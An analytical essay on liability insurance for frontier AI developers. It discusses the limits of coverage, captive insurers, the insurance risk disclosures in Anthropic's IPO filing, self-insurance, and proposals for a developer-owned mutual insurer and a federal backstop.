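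### Price and timing

Perhaps insurers would sell more cover at a price that developers don't want to pay. In the hypothetical example with five developers, doubling the premium to $30 million each would cut the time needed to collect enough premiums to cover a full loss from four years to two. Kalinich's remark that the industry lacks capacity doesn't rule this out, because higher prices should add capacity by attracting some insurers that stay away at lower ones. Without seeing what insurers quoted to OpenAI and Anthropic, outsiders can't tell whether insurers refused to sell more cover or offered it at a high price.

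A developer with plenty of cash might reasonably decline cover for moderate claims, because it can pay them itself and avoid the insurer's margin. It also has less reason to insure against an extreme claim, because a company cannot pay out more than it has. Lawfare calls this the judgment-proof problem. Suppose a developer with $10 billion faces a 1% chance each year of causing $50 billion of damage. The expected damage is $500 million a year, but the developer's own expected loss is only $100 million, because its victims bear the rest. Full insurance would cost the developer at least $500 million a year, and most of that would protect the victims.

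Timing explains another part of the apparent shortage. Even if insurers had had $10 billion of capacity for new claims against OpenAI in October 2025, they might have offered nothing for the New York Times lawsuit, because it was already under way. Comparing the company's cover with the lawsuits it already faced therefore makes the market look worse than it may be. But existing lawsuits can't explain Kalinich's concern, because he was speaking about model providers in general and was worried about a future failure that causes many losses at once.

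Cover of $300 million is not obviously small for liability insurance. Pharmacia needed thirteen insurers to assemble $200 million of directors' and officers' liability cover. CSIS notes that a large company can buy billions of dollars of cover for some risks, but its examples are property, marine cargo and workers' compensation, where insurers have long records of losses. The claims are so exceptionally large that some of the gap between them and the cover would exist even if insurers treated OpenAI like any other large company.

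### The comparison with cyber insurance

The first cyber insurance policies, sold in the late 1990s, also had narrow cover and very low limits. Insurers excluded cyber risks from their ordinary policies and sold separate policies for them. They learned from losses in major breaches at Target, Sony Pictures, Anthem and Equifax between 2013 and 2017, and cyber insurance became a standard product after about twenty years. Insurers lost heavily along the way, so they raised premiums, narrowed cover and built better risk models, as Semafor recounts.

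On this reading, limits for AI are low because the market is young, and they should rise as claims accumulate. Jia and colleagues expect something similar and urge insurers to start with small trial products. Researchers at the Institute for Law & AI are more doubtful that insurers will learn to model AI risks accurately. They point out that insurers did little to reduce their clients' exposure to cyberattacks. However, that criticism is about whether insurers improve safety, and cyber cover became widely available anyway.

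CSIS says correlated losses might keep AI insurance from growing as cyber insurance did, since a cyber breach at one company doesn't automatically spread to others with the same software. But it also cites the 2024 CrowdStrike outage, in which a faulty update to widely used security software disabled computers around the world. Cyber insurers have faced correlated losses too, so correlation alone needn't prevent a market from growing.

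The difference in the number of buyers is less likely to disappear. Cyber insurers could spread their losses over thousands of companies and learn from each year's claims. Insurers of businesses that use AI may be able to do the same, but there will still be only a handful of frontier developers. Growth in cover for AI users could even make insurers more cautious about the developers, because each new policy for a business that relies on a model adds to what they would lose if the model failed. *Bootstrapping Frontier AI Governance by Mutualizing Risk* (Dattani, 2026) is one of the proposals for a mutual insurer owned by the developers. These proposals, like those for a federal backstop, assume that the ordinary market will not provide enough cover.

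## 2026: company disclosures and proposals for shared cover

In October 2025, one anonymous source told the Financial Times that OpenAI had discussed forming a captive insurance company. By June 2026, OpenAI was openly recruiting someone to evaluate the idea. In October 2026, Anthropic described the limits of its insurance in the prospectus for its initial public offering.

### Hiring people to run insurance

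In June 2026, OpenAI was advertising on its website for a Head of Insurance and Risk Management. The new head would work in the treasury department and "lead the evaluation of captive insurance structures", including whether a captive is feasible, where to license it and how much capital it needs. OpenAI wanted someone with substantial experience of setting up and running captives, so its interest in them was probably serious.

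The advertisement doesn't show that OpenAI has a captive. Some of the duties, such as monitoring a captive's performance, would arise only if it had one, but OpenAI may have listed them in case it formed one later. OpenAI said in October 2025 that it had no captive, and nothing public since then suggests that it has formed one.

By April, Anthropic had advertised a similar job, *Head of Insurance & Business Risk*. According to the listing, the work includes deciding when to "insure, self-insure, use captives" or reduce a risk in some other way, and a good candidate can explain when not to buy a policy. In July the company hired Monica Shokrai, who had spent nearly eight years at Google and had earlier been an actuary at Berkshire Hathaway's specialty insurer. She will work with insurers on new kinds of AI cover, according to Musselwhite's *Anthropic appoints Google's Monica Shokrai as Head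 of Business Risk & Insurance* (2026).

Both companies were setting up their insurance departments rather late. More than six months after agreeing to pay authors $1.5 billion, Anthropic wanted its new head of insurance to take over work spread across its legal, facilities, security, product, policy and research teams. The shortage of cover in 2025 may therefore have come from how the companies bought insurance as well as from what insurers would sell. This can't explain much of OpenAI's shortage, because OpenAI already had Aon as its broker.

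### Captives for data centres

Neither job advertisement links captives to lawsuits. Some owners of AI data centres have begun to use captives for their property, and OpenAI or Anthropic could do the same. Anthropic lists experience with data-centre property and experience with captives as separate advantages in a candidate. OpenAI wants its new head to assess the insurance needs of "significant infrastructure investments".

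A property captive pays for damage to its owner's buildings and equipment, and sometimes for income lost during repairs, but it doesn't pay people whom a model has harmed. SpaceX, for example, sells computing capacity to Anthropic. SpaceX could in principle insure against a fire destroying one of the data centres involved, and Anthropic could insure against losing the use of the computers. Neither policy would cover Anthropic if an author sued it.

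Property losses are also easier to estimate, because the cost of rebuilding a data centre roughly limits the loss and insurers have long records of fires. News that either developer had formed a captive would therefore reveal little about its protection against lawsuits unless the company also named the risks covered.

### What Anthropic told investors

Anthropic filed its prospectus on 26 October 2026 in its *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), the document American companies submit before selling shares to the public. The company wrote that its insurance "may not provide sufficient coverage" for AI-related incidents, as Zeballos-Roig reports in *Anthropic warns its insurance may not cover a 'catastrophic AI-related incident'* (2026). It added that one insurer, or the whole industry, might lack the capacity or expertise to cover the harm from a severe incident, according to EconoTimes'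 *Anthropic IPO Filing Warns Catastrophic AI Losses Could Exceed Insurance Capacity* (2026).

The remark about one insurer is unsurprising, since large companies routinely spread their cover over a dozen or more insurers. The remark about the whole industry is much stronger. The mention of expertise also matters, because extra capital would not help insurers who don't know how to evaluate a model.

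However, Anthropic was writing about a catastrophe, which EconoTimes notes the company presented as possible, not as something that had happened. The warning therefore doesn't confirm that insurers had refused to cover Anthropic against more ordinary lawsuits. Elsewhere in the filing, the company mentions "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity" (quoted in Nolan, *Anthropic's S-1 risk factors include human extinction*, 2026), and no insurance market could pay for human extinction, even if insurers understood AI well.

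Companies also write these warnings, called risk factors, partly to protect themselves. Investors can sue if a prospectus leaves out an important risk, so lawyers tend to list remote dangers alongside likely ones and rarely say how likely each one is. Anthropic's risk factors run to 69,800 words (Chakravorti, 2026, *Anthropic's IPO filing spends 69,800 words on AI's risks to investors*). Mowshowitz, who read the filing closely, calls such documents mostly repetitive boilerplate. The Securities and Exchange Commission, the US markets regulator, doesn't vouch for their accuracy. But Anthropic is legally responsible for what it told investors, which makes the warning better evidence than an anonymous remark to a newspaper.

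According to Sellers, Anthropic also disclosed that its insurance had not fully paid for the $1.5 billion copyright settlement. This fits the anonymous claim in 2025 that the company was partly using its own funds. "Not fully" would be accurate whether insurers had paid $50 million or $1 billion. CSIS writes that Anthropic agreed to pay the settlement "from its balance sheet", which could give the impression that insurers contributed nothing. Sellers' wording suggests that they paid something but does not confirm it.

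Anthropic has also given some customers uncapped indemnities, which are promises to compensate them for certain losses with no maximum. If a customer published text written by Anthropic's model Claude and was sued for copyright infringement, an uncapped indemnity for such claims would require Anthropic to pay all of the customer's legal costs and damages. Insurance policies have limits, so Anthropic can't insure the whole of an unlimited promise. Liability policies also often exclude obligations a company takes on by contract. And a single court ruling that Claude's outputs infringe copyright could lead many customers to make claims at once.

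Sellers also mentions rising costs for directors and officers (D&O) insurance. These costs are weaker evidence about AI, because selling shares to the public gives many more people grounds to sue any company's directors, and prospectuses commonly warn of higher D&O costs.

### How the insurance industry reacted

Sellers (2026) reports in *Anthropic's IPO warning on AI catastrophe risk is "a signal"* that the cyber chief of the insurer Liberty used that phrase to describe Anthropic's warning. The article's summary says Anthropic considers its potential risks bigger than the insurance industry, omitting the word "may" from the company's statement. The headline of Law360's *Anthropic 'Existential Risk' Alert Could Rock Insurance Market* suggests that the trade press was excited too.

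The warning that cover may be insufficient probably gave insurers little new information. Kevin Kalinich of Aon had been describing a shortage of capacity for over a year, and any insurer that sold Anthropic a policy would have asked about its risks beforehand. To set a price, an insurer needs to know how likely a catastrophe is and how much it would cost, and neither the warning nor a strong reaction to it provides those figures.

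### Cash in place of cover

The filing gives more detail about Anthropic's ability to pay claims itself. Anthropic had $131 billion on hand, about four times the total it had raised by October 2025 and 87 times the copyright settlement.

However, Anthropic has committed to spend $895.4 billion on computing and infrastructure, including $70 billion within the next 12 months, according to the Associated Press' *Anthropic posts $17B quarterly revenue but losses continue in fresh IPO filing* (2026). If it paid that $70 billion out of its cash and received no other money, it would have $61 billion left. The table compares both sums with the possible awards in the authors' lawsuit, had it gone to trial.

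| Possible cost | Amount | Share of $131 billion | Share of $61 billion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Actual settlement | $1.5 billion | 1% | 2% |
| Ordinary maximum award | $14.5 billion | 11% | 24% |
| Maximum award for wilful infringement | $72.4 billion | 55% | 119% |

The right-hand column is deliberately pessimistic. Anthropic can pay some of its computing bills from revenue, which was $17 billion in the third quarter of 2026. It reported a net loss of $104 billion for the first nine months of the year, but $94 billion of this was an accounting adjustment, and Mowshowitz puts its cash flow for the first half at a positive $3.9 billion.

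Anthropic then raised more money by selling shares at $83 each, which would bring in about $68.5 billion if it sold all 825 million on offer, according to the Milwaukee Sun's *Anthropic prices IPO at USD 83 per share*. Under the terms in Anthropic's registration statement, the banks running the sale could also buy additional shares from the company, which would raise the total. Existing shareholders were selling too, and Anthropic receives nothing from their shares, so its proceeds may be less than $68.5 billion.

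On any of these numbers, Anthropic could now absorb a loss that might have ruined it in 2025. But cash would be a less dependable substitute for insurance if Claude caused a disaster. Customers might leave and investors might refuse to provide more money just as the claims arrived, and Anthropic would still have to pay for computing. An outside insurer's ability to pay doesn't depend on Anthropic's sales in the same way.

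### Disclosures by other developers

OpenAI has also filed for a public share sale, but confidentially, and the Milwaukee Sun reports that its debut is likely in 2027. It will have to publish a prospectus before then, which may give the first official account of its insurance, including whether it acted on the plan for a captive.

SpaceX, which bought the AI developer xAI in February 2026, warns in its *S-1/A* that it could be liable for inaccurate, harmful or illegal output from its chatbot Grok. It also discloses that it is defending a lawsuit over the use of copyrighted works to train its models, and that some of its contracts could require it to defend others against infringement claims and pay their damages.

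SpaceX had set aside $530 million for potential litigation losses as of December 2025, partly because of complaints that Grok had created sexualised images, according to *SpaceX Listed Grok's 'Spicy' Mode as a Risk in Its IPO Filing* (Zeff and Dave, 2026). This is well above the disputed $300 million figure for OpenAI's insurance, but it is an estimate of what lawsuits might cost the whole company, including its rocket business, rather than an amount of insurance cover. Such a provision is normally an entry in the accounts, and the company doesn't have to hold the money separately.

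SpaceX doesn't usually insure its satellites, payloads or launch vehicles, Moneywise reports, so it bears those losses itself. Insurers have sold cover for satellites and launches for decades, so a large company may go without insurance by choice. OpenAI and Anthropic could likewise be choosing to keep some AI risks that they could insure.

Google and Meta have been public companies for years, so they have not needed a new prospectus, and neither is known to have disclosed how much cover it has for AI claims. Both can pay for AI lawsuits from their much larger advertising businesses, so their insurance needs differ from those of a company that sells little besides AI.

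### What self-insurance leaves out

A company that buys insurance has to satisfy its insurer, which can ask how it tests its products, refuse cover until it fixes a problem, or charge less if it takes precautions. CSIS gives the example of American fire codes, which come mainly from private bodies such as the National Fire Protection Association, founded by fire insurance underwriters in 1896. Car insurers likewise funded the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety, whose crash-test ratings have influenced car design for decades. A developer that pays its own claims has no outside insurer to satisfy. If it set up a captive, the only added outside scrutiny would come from a regulator concerned mainly with whether the captive can pay claims.

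How much safety is lost depends on how well an insurer would have controlled the risk. CSIS argues that cyber insurers' requirements determined what corporate cybersecurity looked like in practice. It also argues that cyber insurance matured without the means of verification insurers needed to control risk rather than just price it. Both claims can be true if clients filled in the insurers' questionnaires and nobody checked the answers. An insurer that can't evaluate a frontier model might be no better at controlling its risks.

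Self-insurance has one advantage for safety, because the developer pays for its own mistakes, while a fully insured company might take less care. Anthropic has more to lose now than it did in 2025, so the threat of a large lawsuit should give it a stronger reason to be careful. That incentive weakens once potential damage exceeds what the company owns.

Victims bear the remaining losses. If the company is insured, a licensed insurer holds capital to pay their claims, at least up to the policy limit. If a developer insures itself, payment depends on how much money it has when the case ends, perhaps years later, and in a bankruptcy victims would usually rank behind secured lenders. Chakravorti complains that Anthropic's filing covers the risks to investors at length but has little about the risks to everyone else. The law requires a prospectus to cover risks to investors, but the company doesn't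 have to explain in any other document how it would compensate the public.

The limits now on offer for conventional insurance are too low to solve this problem. If a model caused $50 billion of damage, a $300 million policy would pay for 0.6% of it. Proposals for larger arrangements are meant to bring in both more money and more outside scrutiny.

### A mutual insurer owned by the developers

In September 2026 Dattani, Cristian Trout and Rune Kvist proposed in Lawfare that frontier developers form a mutual insurer, a company owned by its policyholders, who share one another's losses. America's oldest mutual, the Philadelphia Contributionship, was founded in 1752 to insure houses against fire.

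If five developers agreed to split every large loss equally and one of them owed $5 billion, each would pay $1 billion. The other four would lose $4 billion between them through a rival's mistake, so they would have a strong reason to find out what happened and insist on precautions. They would also be better placed to do so than an ordinary insurer, because they build similar models themselves. The paper proposes that the mutual enforce standards, review incidents and pool safety research. It contrasts this with the courts, which it describes as slow and poorly equipped, and where most cases end in a settlement drafted by lawyers without an expert investigation.

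The same example shows why developers might refuse. The developer at fault avoids 80% of its loss, so it has less reason to be careful unless the others can police it. A company that thought itself safer than its rivals would expect to subsidise them. Each member would also have to let competitors examine its incidents and perhaps its models. Rivals that set common rules could use them to keep newcomers out, which would interest competition authorities. A developer with Anthropic's cash or SpaceX's tolerance for uninsured losses may see little reason to join voluntarily.

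Sharing losses also works only if they fall on different members at different times. If a court ruled that training on copyrighted books was unlawful, each of the five might owe $5 billion at once, and each would end up paying as much as it would have without the mutual. The benefits would then have to come from better safety.

The authors have a commercial interest in this debate because they come from AIUC, a specialist AI insurance firm. Trout disclosed his job there in a post for the Institute for Law & AI. A mutual might compete with such a firm or hire it, so this interest could lead them to favor or oppose one, but it doesn't affect the arithmetic of a small pool.

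### A federal backstop

CSIS wants Congress to prepare a federal backstop, a government promise to pay losses above what private insurers can bear. The proposal's main model is the Price-Anderson Act of 1957, which covers losses from nuclear accidents in two layers. Each reactor operator buys private insurance. If an accident costs more than the insurance covers, every operator in the country contributes up to a fixed amount per reactor. The act caps the industry's liability at the total of these two layers, and Congress decides how to handle any losses above the cap.

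A version for AI would have far fewer contributors, because the United States has more than 90 power reactors but only a handful of frontier developers. If five developers each bought $300 million of private cover and promised to contribute up to $1 billion after a disaster, the two layers would provide up to $5.3 billion for an accident at one of them. The government or the victims would bear any loss above that, and increasing the contributions enough to prevent this could bankrupt the weaker developers.

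CSIS isn't entirely consistent about the design, since in its key judgements it calls instead for a backstop modelled on the Terrorism Risk Insurance Act. Under that law, the government pays a large share of insurers' terrorism losses above a threshold and can recover money later through charges on policyholders. Price-Anderson makes the companies that create the danger pay for one another's accidents, while the terrorism law spreads the cost over businesses that buy insurance. For AI, the choice would determine whether OpenAI and its competitors or their customers pay for the losses.

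The terrorism model better fits CSIS's main worry, that correlated losses will drive insurers away from businesses that use AI. A backstop would let those insurers keep selling policies. It might do much less for a developer facing a copyright lawsuit, which is expensive but not a sudden disaster affecting many policyholders.

The usual objection to a backstop is that developers would keep the profits from risky models while taxpayers bore the worst losses. Charging developers in advance would help, but the government would need to know how likely a catastrophe was, and it has no better data than insurers do. If Congress also copied Price-Anderson's cap on liability, some victims would lose their right to full compensation. CSIS proposes phasing in the backstop after a national database of AI incidents has begun to provide the missing data. It also wants licensed outside organisations to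 check developers' and users' precautions.

That would leave private bodies setting and checking many of the safety rules. CSIS acknowledges that insurers are not democratically accountable and needn't weigh public interests beyond their own losses. It responds that legislation is often too slow, and notes that Congress debated cybersecurity laws from the mid-1990s into the 2020s but passed only narrow ones. The backstop would also need an act of Congress, so it could be delayed in the same way.
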